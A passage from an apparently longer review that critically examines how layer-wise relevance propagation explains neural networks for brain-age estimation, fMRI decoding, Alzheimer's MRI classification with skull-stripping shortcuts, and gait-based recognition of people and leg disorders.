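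The right lateral ventricle ranked first in both models across all four datasets. It also ranked first in three of the datasets taken separately, including one of adults aged 18 to 35. These rankings support the importance of the ventricles more strongly than the correlation of 0.69 does, because the models had different designs and training data, and dividing by the number of voxels removes the advantage of larger regions. But the edge of a ventricle is one of the sharpest contrasts in a T1 image, and Hofmann and colleagues warn that even untrained networks can respond to strong contrasts. Some of the relevance there may therefore have little to do with age.

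The exception was ADNI, whose participants were the oldest. In that dataset, the third ventricle ranked highest for Pyment, just ahead of the right lateral ventricle (0.153 against 0.151). For BrainAgeNeXt, both halves of the cerebellum ranked highest, and the right lateral ventricle was fifth. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce link the cerebellum's high ranking to evidence that it begins to shrink in the mid-fifties.

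But the cerebellum is not among Pyment's top five regions for the same people. Because the people are the same, the difference between the two models must come from the networks, the preparation of the scans or the way LRP was applied. The researchers used the Pyment developers' own version of LRP for one model and a general software library for the other, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the strength of the maps. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, reviewed about 409 studies and found that researchers in this field often choose explanation methods without considering their weaknesses. Explanations of brain-age networks applied to multiple sclerosis have contradicted one another.

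Both models underestimated the ages of the people in ADNI, by 4.9 years for Pyment and 2.6 for BrainAgeNeXt, and these people's ventricles were smaller than is normal for their age. Since the ventricles had ranked so high in the maps, the two researchers suggest that the participants really had unusually young brains, perhaps because ADNI selects very healthy controls. The measured volumes support this, but the models tended to underestimate the ages of old people in general, so only part of the gap may be real.

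### Decoding what a person is looking at

The scans discussed so far show the brain's structure. Functional MRI (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity, and a network can use it to guess what someone is seeing or doing. Before researchers applied LRP to fMRI, Sturm and colleagues used it in 2016 to explain how a network classified single trials of EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp with precise timing but poor spatial detail.

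For fMRI, Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues (2018) built DeepLight, a system described in *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models*. They used recordings of 100 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. In the scanner, these people did a memory task with pictures of body parts, faces, places or tools, shown in 25-second blocks of one type each. The scanner recorded one brain volume every 0.72 seconds, and DeepLight had to identify the picture type from a single volume.

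DeepLight cuts each volume into horizontal slices, and eight convolutional layers reduce every slice to 960 numbers. Two LSTMs then process the sequence of slices, one from the bottom of the brain to the top and the other from top to bottom. The last layer calculates a probability for each of the four types from the LSTMs' final outputs. The LSTMs therefore connect different heights in the brain, and the network classifies each volume without using the ones before or after it. LRP runs back through the system with the epsilon rule and, as in LSTMs for text, gives the gates no relevance.

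Thomas and colleagues trained the system on 70 people and tested it on the other 30. It classified 69 per cent of the test volumes correctly, where guessing would achieve 25 per cent. They compared it with three standard methods of mapping brain activity:

- The general linear model (GLM) takes one voxel at a time and estimates how its signal changes with the type of picture.
- Searchlight analysis trains a small classifier on each sphere of neighbouring voxels, here with a radius of 5.6 millimetres, and maps how accurate each one is.
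- The whole-brain lasso is a linear classifier of all voxels together, trained so that most of its weights become zero.

The searchlight reached 60 per cent and the lasso 48 per cent when trained on the same 70 people. The GLM does not classify. The searchlight did better than DeepLight when both were trained on ten or fewer people, so the network's advantage depends on a fairly large dataset.

### Maps of groups, individuals and single moments

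To judge the maps, Thomas and colleagues used NeuroSynth, a database that links terms in published articles to the brain locations those articles report. For instance, a location counts as related to faces if articles that use the word "face" report activity there more often than other articles do. As with the atrophy maps for Alzheimer's disease, the comparison is with earlier research on groups of people.

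For the group maps, the researchers averaged DeepLight's relevance over the test participants and kept the highest tenth of the values. All four methods linked places to the parahippocampal area, which is known to respond to scenes. DeepLight, the GLM and the lasso linked faces to the right fusiform face area, but the searchlight did not, and no method linked faces to the left fusiform face area. Only DeepLight linked body parts to the postcentral gyrus. No method found the expected activity for tools in the left postcentral gyrus, although the paper's summary says DeepLight found every expected region.

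DeepLight also highlighted regions that the other methods did not, including the orbitofrontal cortex for faces and the temporoparietal junction for tools. Thomas and colleagues point out that the first has a role in processing emotions in faces and the second in telling one's own actions from those of others. These explanations are plausible, but most brain regions have some known function that would fit. Activity in the temporoparietal junction helped DeepLight tell tools from three other types of picture, but a separate experiment would be needed to show that the region has a role in seeing tools.

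For individuals, the researchers used an F1 score to measure the overlap between each person's map and the NeuroSynth regions. DeepLight scored higher than all three other methods for body parts and faces. For places it beat the GLM and the lasso but not the searchlight, and for tools the other methods generally did better. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, describes DeepLight's maps as more consistent with the literature than the alternatives, which is too general given the results for tools. Thomas and colleagues attribute the tool results to the network's focus on the temporoparietal junction. If so, a correct explanation of the network scored low because the network used an unexpected region.

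The comparison also favoured DeepLight because its individual maps included only volumes that it had classified correctly and that were recorded between 5 and 15 seconds after the start of a block, when the blood signal should be strongest. The researchers had a good reason to leave out errors, since little can be learned from a wrong answer about how the network recognises faces. But this selection probably also made the maps cleaner, and the researchers did not apply it to the other methods.

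LRP's most distinctive use here is to map a single volume. The GLM and the lasso do not do this by themselves because they fit one set of weights to many volumes. In the example Thomas and colleagues show, the map of one volume resembles the person's average map. DeepLight classified that person's volumes more accurately than anyone else's, so other people's single-volume maps may be less clear.

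They also tracked the maps through one block of faces and one of places, averaging over participants at each moment. At first the network gave similar probabilities to all four types. As its predictions became more certain, relevance moved into the expected regions, where it began to peak about 5 seconds after the block started. The researchers kept the top tenth of each map regardless of its values, so the growing score cannot explain this shift. For comparison, they multiplied the lasso's weights by the signal at each moment, which is what LRP does in a linear model. Those maps changed much less and matched the expected regions less well throughout.

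This is good evidence that DeepLight used different parts of the scan as the block went on, but weaker evidence about when events happened in the brain. The blood signal lags several seconds behind nerve cell activity, so relevance that peaks after 5 seconds indicates when the scan contained a usable signal. The person had recognised the face well before then.

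## Can LRP expose a brain-scan classifier that relies on the wrong cue?

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was reacting to small, unintended movements by its questioners. Researchers now use the name for models that rely on the wrong cue, like the newsgroup classifier that recognised posts about space partly by the names of regular contributors.

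In the best-known case from image recognition, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to a classifier that was good at finding horses in photographs, and the maps highlighted a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes similar cases in medicine, such as a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays by using markers that differed between hospitals. As with the newsgroup posts, test accuracy does not reveal these shortcuts.

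A misleading cue in a brain scan can lie in the same place as a real sign of disease. This makes an LRP map of the scan much harder to judge than one that highlights a copyright tag in a horse photo, because the tag is clearly not part of the horse.

### Eight versions of the same scans

Before training a network on brain scans, researchers often run skull-stripping software, which sets everything outside the brain to zero. This removes the scalp and skull but creates a sharp artificial edge around the brain. If the software draws that edge slightly differently in patients, a network could use the difference to recognise them.

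Maps in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022) had already raised this suspicion. In the networks for skull-stripped scans, relevance was highest where the brain meets the surrounding fluid. Christian Tinauer and others at the Medical University of Graz then designed a test, published in 2025 as *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*. They cite work by Böhle, Eitel, Hofmann and their colleagues in support of skull-stripping, so the question also applies to those groups' maps.

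The researchers took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy controls from ADNI. They matched the groups for age and sex and kept each person's scans in the same part of the data. They warped every scan to a standard brain and scaled its brightness to that of the white matter. They then made eight versions of each scan, with or without the skull, and either in grey scale or in black and white at one of three thresholds. In the black-and-white versions, a voxel is white if its brightness exceeds 13.75, 27.5 or 41.25 per cent of the white matter's. The lowest threshold leaves most of the brain white, so a scan without the skull shows little more than the brain's outline. As the threshold rises, the fluid-filled ventricles become visible, followed by the area around the hippocampus.

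For each version, the researchers trained the same small network up to 30 times, using ten random divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights, and discarded runs that failed to converge. They made the relevance maps with the positive-only rule. The table shows the mean accuracy on test scans and how closely the maps match those of the reference version, which used stripped scans in grey scale. To measure overlap, they highlighted the voxels that hold the top 40 per cent of relevance in each map, then divided the number highlighted in both maps by the number highlighted in at least one.

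| Version | Accuracy (per cent) | Map correlation | Map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head, grey scale | 71.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Whole head, 13.75% threshold | 62.51 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Whole head, 27.5% threshold | 72.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Whole head, 41.25% threshold | 77.95 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Stripped, grey scale (reference) | 81.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripped, 13.75% threshold | 78.12 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
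| Stripped, 27.5% threshold | 79.57 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Stripped, 41.25% threshold | 81.56 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy on grey-scale scans by more than ten percentage points. Removing all shades of grey from the stripped scans lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 3.5 points. So a network can classify these scans about as well from the shape of the brain and its cavities as from the full image.

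The researchers also compared each version with the reference run by run, on overall accuracy and on accuracy for patients and for controls. After correction for multiple testing, 120 of 600 comparisons showed a significant difference, but only 13 of those involved stripped black-and-white scans. This does not prove that the stripped versions were as good as the reference, because each test set contained only about 300 scans, many of them of the same people, and a real difference of three or four points could easily go undetected.

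### What the map comparison adds

Relevance in the reference maps lay mostly along the brain's outer edge. That alone could not identify the cue, because the cortex is there too and a network might have been using its texture. The black-and-white scans, which contain no texture, tested this possibility. Accuracy barely changed, and relevance stayed in broadly similar places.

The similarity of the maps is weaker evidence than the accuracies. Voxels with a value of zero get no relevance, so all maps of stripped scans are blank outside the brain, which makes them resemble one another whatever the networks do inside it. The overlaps are also modest. An overlap of 0.31 means that two maps highlighting equal numbers of voxels share just under half of them. For the top 10 per cent of relevance, the highest overlap was 0.17. To interpret these figures, one would need to know how similar the maps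 are for two networks that learned from grey-scale stripped scans but started from different weights. The reference row does not show this, because it compares the maps with themselves.

The choice of measure also matters. The whole-head scans with the lowest threshold scored 0.87 against the reference on an index of structural similarity, about the same as the stripped scans with the middle threshold (0.86). But the maps for those whole-head scans had almost no highlighted voxels in common with the reference maps.

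### Preprocessing artefact or real anatomy?

The Graz researchers conclude that skull-stripping induced a Clever Hans effect, but their accuracies support a narrower claim. A black-and-white brain image still shows enlarged ventricles and lost tissue, and the researchers chose their thresholds to preserve these patterns. Shrinkage is a less specific cue than one might like, but unlike a copyright tag, it is a real consequence of Alzheimer's disease, and doctors look for it.

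Skull-stripping could raise accuracy in at least three ways. It removes tissue unrelated to the disease, makes the brain's real outline easier to detect, and may add errors that differ between patients and controls. Only the last would be an artefact in the strict sense. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports a smaller gain from skull-stripping, from 78.2 to 82.0 per cent on MRI scans. It attributes the gain to removing irrelevant features, but an increase in accuracy fits any of the three explanations.

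The whole-head scans with the highest threshold provide some evidence that the networks use anatomy. These scans have no stripping edge, yet the networks reached 77.95 per cent accuracy on them, about two-thirds of the way from the whole-head grey-scale result to the reference. Stronger contrast between tissue and fluid may therefore account for much of the benefit. But for one group of these scans the relevance maps also highlighted the skull, so part of the accuracy may have come from outside the brain.

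If the warping software fitted every brain perfectly to the template, all brains would have the same outline. The remaining differences in outline depend on how much tissue a person has lost and on where the fitting failed, and shrinkage makes failures more likely. The network may therefore be using a cue that is partly anatomy and partly preprocessing.

The supplement to *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* contains better evidence for the researchers' view. They applied the trained networks to 759 scans from two studies in Austria, one of patients and one of healthy people. Accuracy held up on whole-head grey-scale scans, at 72.31 per cent, but fell to 72.90 per cent on stripped grey-scale scans, so the ten-point advantage of skull-stripping disappeared. Accuracy was lower still on the stripped scans with the two lower thresholds, at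 58.47 and 52.20 per cent. The number of brain voxels also differed systematically between the Austrian and ADNI scans after stripping, but not in the whole-head scans. The networks' estimate of healthy brain size may therefore have depended on how the software had cut out the ADNI brains.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell from 72.74 to 51.93 per cent on the unstripped whole-head scans with the middle threshold. Brightness differences between scanners might be responsible, because they would change which voxels pass the threshold. It is also unclear whether the networks lost the signal or only needed a different cut-off. The reported AUC values match the average of the accuracies for patients and controls in every version, as they would if the researchers had calculated them from yes-or-no decisions. They therefore do not show whether patients still tended to get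 higher scores than controls.

The experiments show that brain shape is enough to reach the usual accuracy and that the gain from skull-stripping did not carry over to new scans. They do not distinguish shrinkage from stripping errors. One way to do so would be to test the trained reference network on the same scans with the tissue unchanged, but with the edge of the brain mask moved by a voxel or the skull stripped by different software. If the predictions changed, the edge itself would be a cue. This would test the original network, whereas the experiments with black-and-white scans and with filled-in multiple sclerosis lesions required new networks.

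### Sorting relevance maps by strategy

An average map can hide a shortcut that affects only some predictions. If a tenth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag, the tag will be faint in the average, and someone who looks at a few individual maps may miss it. Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper, sorts a large number of maps into groups with similar patterns. It works as follows:

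1. Compute a relevance map for every prediction and reduce its resolution.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair of maps h_i and h_j, for example as s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), and keep only the links between near neighbours.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and calculate L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D contains each map's total similarity to the others.
4. Use the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues as new coordinates for the maps, and group maps that lie close together.

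The eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are. For example, if four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2 (ignoring each map's similarity to itself). There is one zero for each separate group, so the jump after the second eigenvalue shows that there are two groups. Real maps never form perfectly separate groups, so researchers look for the largest gap between successive eigenvalues.

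*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* applies this procedure to iron-sensitive R2* maps. Iron levels often increase in the basal ganglia of people with Alzheimer's disease. The data were 226 scans of 117 patients and 226 scans of 219 controls. Networks trained on whole-head scans were 64.2 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 77.0 per cent with stripped scans, and 75.9 per cent with whole-head scans and a training penalty for relevance outside the brain.

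The last two networks were about equally accurate, but their relevance maps formed different groups. For the network trained on stripped scans, the groups seemed to reflect brain masks and volumes, and they merged once the researchers warped all the maps to a standard brain. Warping the maps from the network trained with the penalty revealed three groups. One contained only patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia. Another contained mostly controls and had equal relevance on both sides. The third was mixed and highlighted the left basal ganglia and nearby tissue.

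Given what is known about iron, the location in the basal ganglia supports the idea that the penalty led to more biologically meaningful patterns. The study also takes the match between groups and diagnoses as a sign of this, but the match doesn't support it, because a shortcut could produce the same result. If every patient's scan had a hospital's mark in the corner, a network that used the mark would also produce one type of map for patients and another for controls.

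Delzer and Bender found that grouping the maps often fails even when researchers know what they are looking for. They trained networks on photographs and microscope images. In most of their datasets, they made a misleading cue match the class in nearly all of 1,000 images, leaving as few as ten exceptions in a group. They then made maps with a close relative of LRP and used spectral clustering to try to find the exceptions.

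The methods recovered the groups almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of the background behind a square. When the cue was the strength of a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling people, only 20 per cent of the 30 images in one supposed group of exceptions belonged there. The methods found no usable groups when the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender, and the clusters often followed the background colour instead. In one set of tissue images, the method picked up a black bar that covered part of a few pictures instead of the colour difference between images from two hospitals.

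Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results in Delzer and Bender's study. After trying many settings, they had to draw the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, and they doubt that someone who did not know the cue in advance could have done so. The study did not include MRI scans, and its groups of exceptions were deliberately tiny. Still, a cue such as a slight shift in a brain's outline resembles their difficult cases more than a copyright tag does, so failing to find a suspicious group in brain maps is weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

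### Removing a shortcut that researchers have found

Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of repairing a network. They measured success by average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to images that fit the misleading pattern and images that break it. In the watermark task, the best method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, raised this average from the uncorrected network's 51.3 per cent to 79.6 per cent. The method changes images until the network's decision flips, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it has not, the method adds the changed image to the training data.

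This method came first in six of nine comparisons, but Bender is one of its inventors, and the teacher in these tests was a network trained on unbiased data. The other four methods need to know which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender used spectral clustering to identify those images, the repair sometimes made the classifier worse. On images of ovarian follicles, one method raised accuracy from 72.5 to 79.8 per cent with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8 per cent with labels from the clusters.

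Tinauer and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2022 and made the relevance map part of the training. After every prediction, their software computes a map R with the positive-only rule and compares it with a mask M, which is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. The network then minimises

loss = cross-entropy − Σ_i M_i · R_i

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions. The second term lowers the loss as relevance inside the brain increases. Because relevance is conserved, this also reduces the relevance outside the brain. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, which LRP divides among the voxels, so the cross-entropy is about 0.11. If the relevance inside the brain totals 0.50, the loss is −0.39. If training raises that total to 0.85 without changing the prediction, the loss falls to −0.74.

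They tested this relevance-guided training on 264 scans of 128 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 378 scans of 290 controls, all from one scanner. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over five divisions of the data, for scans in their original position and scans aligned to a standard brain by each of two methods.

| Training | Not aligned | Linear alignment | Non-linear warping |
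|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.26 | 74.27 | 77.61 |
| Skull-stripped | 77.66 | 79.45 | 82.13 |
| Whole head, relevance-guided | 80.66 | 86.19 | 83.50 |

Guidance changed the relevance maps even more than the accuracy. Relevance was highest in the scalp and skull for unguided networks given whole-head scans. In the guided networks, it was highest in deep grey and white matter beside the ventricles, and the top tenth of voxels held about 75 per cent of the total, up from about 20 per cent.

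The gain on whole-head scans suggests that guidance changed what the networks computed and not just how their maps looked. The size of the gain is uncertain because results varied by several points between divisions of the data and there was no separate test set. Tinauer and colleagues selected both kinds of network by their accuracy on the same held-out scans that they used to report performance, and guided networks also had to have 90 per cent of their relevance inside the brain. A logistic regression on the volumes of the brain, the grey matter and the ventricles reached 82.00 per cent, better than all but two of the guided networks and all but one of the others.

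### A better map without a better model

After guided training, a map with relevance inside the brain is no longer independent evidence that the network does not use the skull, because the loss rewards such maps. A network can satisfy the loss while still using the skull. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 is a brain voxel with a value of 3 and x2 is a skull voxel with a value of 1. The output is 2, and the positive-only rule assigns all of it to the brain voxel, so the loss does not penalize the map. Yet setting the skull voxel to zero would raise the output to 3. Training could therefore move information about the skull into negative contributions, which this rule leaves out of the map.

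The loss may also have influenced where relevance fell within the brain. The mask covered the whole brain, so relevance in the cortex counted as much as relevance near the ventricles. But each convolutional filter covers several neighbouring voxels, so a network that uses the cortex will tend to place some relevance outside the mask, which the loss penalises. Deep tissue avoids this penalty even if it is not the best place to look for Alzheimer's disease. Tinauer and colleagues suggest several medical explanations for the deep location, including white matter damage, iron and larger ventricles, but acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between them. Altering the scalp in test scans and measuring the change in the guided networks' predictions would at least show whether the networks had stopped using the scalp.

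Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, directly tested whether better maps go with better models. They made artificial images in which a network had to tell one cross from two, and added a box whose position indicated the answer. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got an AUC of 0 on test images where the box's position was reversed. Penalising gradients outside the crosses moved the maps away from the box and improved the results, although training was unstable.

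The researchers trained another network on images in which they had shuffled all pixels outside the area around the crosses. It also performed well on the reversed images, but its maps still highlighted the box. A map can therefore look wrong even when the model has learned the right task.

Viviano and colleagues trained networks on two medical imaging tasks in which the disease was more common at one site or in one type of view, then changed this relationship in the test data. Training with experts' masks improved performance on the changed data, but networks whose maps agreed better with the masks did not reliably generalise better. The researchers measured agreement using gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, so they did not directly test LRP or the Graz loss. Their results still suggest a limit on any method of this kind, because the cause of poor generalisation may have no particular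 location. For instance, a scanner's overall contrast affects every voxel inside the brain, so a brain mask cannot exclude it.

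## How does a network recognise a person, or a disorder, from gait?

A recording of someone's walk reflects who they are, any injury or disease they have, and the circumstances of that day. A network can use any of these, and nobody can tell just from looking at the curves which it used.

### What the curves measure

A force plate is a sensor in the floor that measures the ground reaction force, the force with which the ground pushes back on the foot. In ordinary walking, the vertical component of this force rises to a peak as the leg takes the body's weight, dips while the body passes over the foot, and peaks again as the foot pushes off. The fore-aft component first brakes the body and then drives it forward. The side-to-side component is usually the smallest of the three. Cameras that track markers on the skin measure joint angles, such as how far the knee is bent.

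A gait cycle begins when one foot touches the ground and ends when the same foot touches it again. The foot is on the ground for roughly the first 60 per cent of the cycle (the stance phase) and in the air for the rest (the swing phase). Clinicians divide stance into shorter phases, including the loading response, when the leg takes over the body's weight; mid-stance, when the body moves over the foot; and terminal stance, when the leg drives the body forward.

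Steps differ in duration, so researchers stretch or compress every curve to 101 points. If one stance phase lasts 0.6 seconds and another 0.8 seconds, the point at 20 per cent falls at 0.12 seconds in the first and 0.16 seconds in the second. This lines up the same events in different walks, but it discards how long each step took. Researchers also divide the forces by body weight. A network therefore has to rely mainly on the shape of the curves, which still depends partly on walking speed.

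### What identified particular people

*Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* uses recordings of 29 healthy, physically active women and 28 healthy, physically active men, with a mean age of 23. In a single session, each person walked a ten-metre path 20 times at their chosen speed. They first made 20 practice walks to find a starting point from which they would step on the force plates naturally. A smiley face on the opposite wall kept them from looking at the floor.

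The models had to identify a person from a single walk, which guessing would get right less than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers randomly divided each person's 20 walks among ten equal parts of the data. They trained each model on eight parts (16 walks per person), used one to decide when to stop training and tested on the last, then repeated this until every part had served as the test set.

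The relevance maps pointed to different features for different people:

- For subject 6, besides the extension of both ankles late in stance, the bending of the right knee and hip as the right foot landed was important. The vertical force was most relevant at the end of stance on both sides, which fits the ankle result.
- For subject 21, the most relevant input was the sideways force at about 10 per cent of the stride.
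- For subject 28, it was the vertical force at about 90 per cent.
- Subject 37 was the only one of the six people whose joint-angle maps the paper shows to be identified mainly by the swing phase, in which the ankles bent strongly.

Horst and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use such a signature to tailor treatment. For subject 6, they mention strengthening the muscles that extend the ankle, or using insoles to reduce the forces late in stance. The maps do not support this use. Everyone in the study was healthy, and the models learned what distinguishes each person from the other 56, which need not be harmful or even unusual in the wider population. If several people with the same ankle movement had joined the study, the models would have needed other features to recognise subject 6, even if subject 6 walked exactly the same way.

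Relevance also tended to be similar on the left and right sides of the body. The researchers take this as a sign that symmetries and asymmetries are important for recognising people. A simpler explanation is that both legs of a healthy person move in much the same way, so both carry the same information. A linear model that adds the two ankle angles would give relevance to both without comparing them. One could test whether a model uses asymmetry by replacing the left leg's curves with those from another walk by the same person, or by making the two legs artificially alike, and checking whether recognition gets worse.

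### Did the task need a deep network?

The study compared two linear models with fully connected networks of various sizes and with convolutional networks. One linear model was an SVM, whose training penalises large weights. The other was a one-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which corrects the weights in small steps and is the usual way to train neural networks.

The table gives results for ground reaction forces. To measure sensitivity to noise, the researchers added random disturbances to one input after another and recorded how quickly accuracy fell, so lower values are better. The last column is the coefficient of variation of the relevance, which is roughly its standard deviation across a person's 20 walks divided by the size of that person's average relevance.

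| Model | Accuracy (per cent) | Sensitivity to weak noise | Sensitivity to strong noise | Variation of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 100.0 | 4.0 | 35.4 | 0.31 |
| Linear network | 95.4 | 40.5 | 47.6 | 4.31 |
| Fully connected, 64 neurons per layer | 88.3 | 16.2 | 37.8 | 1.31 |
| Fully connected, 1,024 neurons per layer | 98.8 | 5.4 | 32.4 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional, CNN-A | 99.1 | 6.1 | 33.1 | 0.30 |
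| Convolutional, CNN-C3 | 99.2 | 12.2 | 38.0 | 0.35 |

The deep networks were more robust than the linear network, and their relevance was more consistent. Horst and colleagues conclude that deep networks therefore have great potential compared with linear methods, but these advantages don't extend to the SVM, which is also linear. The SVM had the highest accuracy, was the least sensitive to four of the seven kinds of noise in the paper's main comparison, and had relevance as consistent as CNN-A's. Its lead in accuracy was larger when the models received only the bending and straightening of the leg joints, with the SVM reaching 99.8 per cent, CNN-C3 97.0 and CNN-A 92.0.

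The two linear models probably differ because of how they were trained. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve have almost the same value, so very different weights can give almost the same prediction. Suppose two neighbouring inputs both equal 0.5. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, they contribute 0.25 each. With weights of 5 and −4, they contribute 2.5 and −2. Both predictions are 0.5, but the relevance maps are very different. The model with weights of 5 and −4 is also fragile, because a disturbance of 0.2 in the first input changes its output by 1, compared with 0.1 in the other model.

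An SVM avoids the second solution because it penalises large weights. Gradient descent has no such penalty here. It starts from random weights and changes them only in ways that affect the predictions on the training data. If the two weights start at 4.5 and −4.5, their effects cancel, so training can add 0.5 to each and leave the rest of the random start in place. Each of the ten training runs would then produce a different map. This is an inference from how the methods work, but it fits the paper's remark that the SVM is consistent because its training is regularised.

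How consistent the relevance is therefore depends partly on the training method. Consistency also doesn't prove that a map is right, since a rule that always gave the whole score to the first input would be very consistent. But the low values do show that the maps of the SVM and CNN-A do not mostly reflect chance differences between walks or training runs.

The agreement between models is more informative. For a linear model, LRP reduces to multiplying each input by its weight, so the SVM's map follows directly from its calculation. The researchers found that the convolutional networks' maps highlighted similar features in most cases. They judged this mainly by eye, but it suggests that the patterns in the deeper models' maps were not artefacts of LRP.

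Recognising people in this dataset did not require deep networks, nor was a new method needed to explain the best classifier. The result might differ with more varied walks or with thousands of people, since a larger dataset is more likely to include two people who walk almost alike. *Individuality decoded by running patterns* repeats the common comparison of gait with fingerprints and cites an experiment in which the pressure under the feet was enough to tell 104 people apart with over 99 per cent accuracy, but that is still a small group.

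### A lasting trait or the conditions of one session?

Each person attended only one session, so every test walk came from the same session as the walks the models had learned from. The results show that the models could match a walk to others from that session, but not whether they would recognise the same person a week later. Horst and colleagues cite earlier research in which gait patterns changed over time and revealed people's emotions and fatigue. If subject 6 was tired or had a sore foot that day, this would have affected all 20 walks and could have become part of the "signature".

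Marker placement is a particular concern for the joint angles. An assessor attached 62 markers to each person, and their exact positions inevitably differ between people. A misplaced marker affects every walk in the session, so a model could learn to recognise the error. Each person was measured by only one of two assessors, so a difference in how the assessors placed markers could also have helped the model narrow down the candidates.

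Marker placement cannot explain why recognition worked, because the SVM recognised everyone from the force-plate measurements alone, and markers cannot affect those. Mood, tiredness and walking speed could still have affected the forces. Marker placement may have influenced the joint-angle maps, although the researchers standardised the angles separately for each walk, which should remove an error that shifts a whole curve by a few degrees. Errors that change the curve's shape would remain, as when a tilted knee axis makes some of the bending look like rotation.

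The direct test is to train a model on data from one day and test it on data from another. *Individuals have unique muscle activation signatures as revealed during gait and pedaling* (Hug, Vogel and colleagues, 2019) did this with the electrical activity of eight leg muscles instead of forces or angles. Of the 80 participants, 53 returned on another day. An SVM matched up to 99.28 per cent of movement cycles to the right person when it had trained on other cycles from the same day, and up to 91.22 per cent when it trained on the first day and was tested on the second.

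Most of what the model had learned therefore still applied on the second day. But the error rate rose from 0.7 to 8.8 per cent, so results from a single session overstate how reliably a model recognises people. The model needed data from only two muscles to exceed 80 per cent accuracy within a day, but from four or five to do so between days. Some of the loss in accuracy may come from placing the electrodes slightly differently, which is also a problem with markers.

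Aeles, Horst and colleagues (2021) brought LRP into this line of research in *Revealing the unique features of each individual's muscle activation signatures*, applying it to a linear SVM that identified 78 people as they walked and pedalled. They found that the relevance maps were highly consistent across days and conditions, and that the choice of training data had little influence on them. This evidence, which the 2019 gait study lacked, makes a lasting individual pattern much more plausible.

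The later muscle study is not fully independent of the earlier one, since François Hug worked on both and they used the same kind of recordings. Its maps also combine the model's weights with the muscle activity. In a linear model with fixed weights, relevance changes only when the input does, so similar maps on two days mean that the muscles behaved similarly wherever the weights were large. That is useful to know about the muscles, but it isn't a separate check on LRP. Consistent muscle activity also doesn't guarantee that the force-curve features that identified subject 6 or subject 21 would last. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* cites an earlier follow-up study by members of the group that reported persistence over a year, though without LRP maps.

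In running, much of the recorded pattern can depend on temporary conditions such as footwear. For *Identification of subject-specific responses to footwear during running*, Horst, Hoitz and colleagues had 30 men run ten times each in five conditions: barefoot, in their own shoes and in three standard models. From the forces under the right foot, SVMs identified the runner across all footwear in 89.7 per cent of cases. They identified the exact combination of runner and footwear, out of 150, in 95.7 per cent.

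Models could thus recognise both the runner, despite a change of shoes, and the shoes themselves. A model trained and tested on one condition can use both kinds of information without losing accuracy. In the journal version of the footwear study, most relevance in the LRP maps for the combined task fell in the first 5 to 20 per cent of stance, shortly after the foot lands. The vertical force received the least relevance in every task, whereas in the 2019 study it was used to identify several of the walkers. The features that identify a person may therefore differ between activities.

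### Recognising hip, knee and ankle disorders

In *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2019) tried to recognise leg disorders, a task more relevant to doctors than identifying patients. Their recordings came from an Austrian rehabilitation centre and covered 62 healthy people and 132 patients, of whom 37 had a hip disorder, 52 a knee disorder and 43 an ankle disorder. The disorders included fractures, torn ligaments and joint replacements, and each patient had one affected leg.

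Each person contributed five walks. The input was 606 numbers, made up of the three force components under each foot at 101 points per curve. The researchers kept all of a person's walks in the same part of the data, so the accuracies are a more trustworthy guide to new patients.

The table shows the mean accuracy in per cent after the researchers scaled all forces to the same range. "Baseline" is the accuracy of always naming the largest group.

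| Task | Baseline | Linear SVM | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy or any disorder | 68.0 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Healthy or hip | 62.6 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 85.5 |
| Healthy or knee | 54.4 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 85.9 |
| Healthy or ankle | 59.0 | 87.6 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| Hip, knee or ankle | 39.4 | 51.8 | 47.4 | 50.7 |
| Healthy, hip, knee or ankle | 32.0 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 57.5 |

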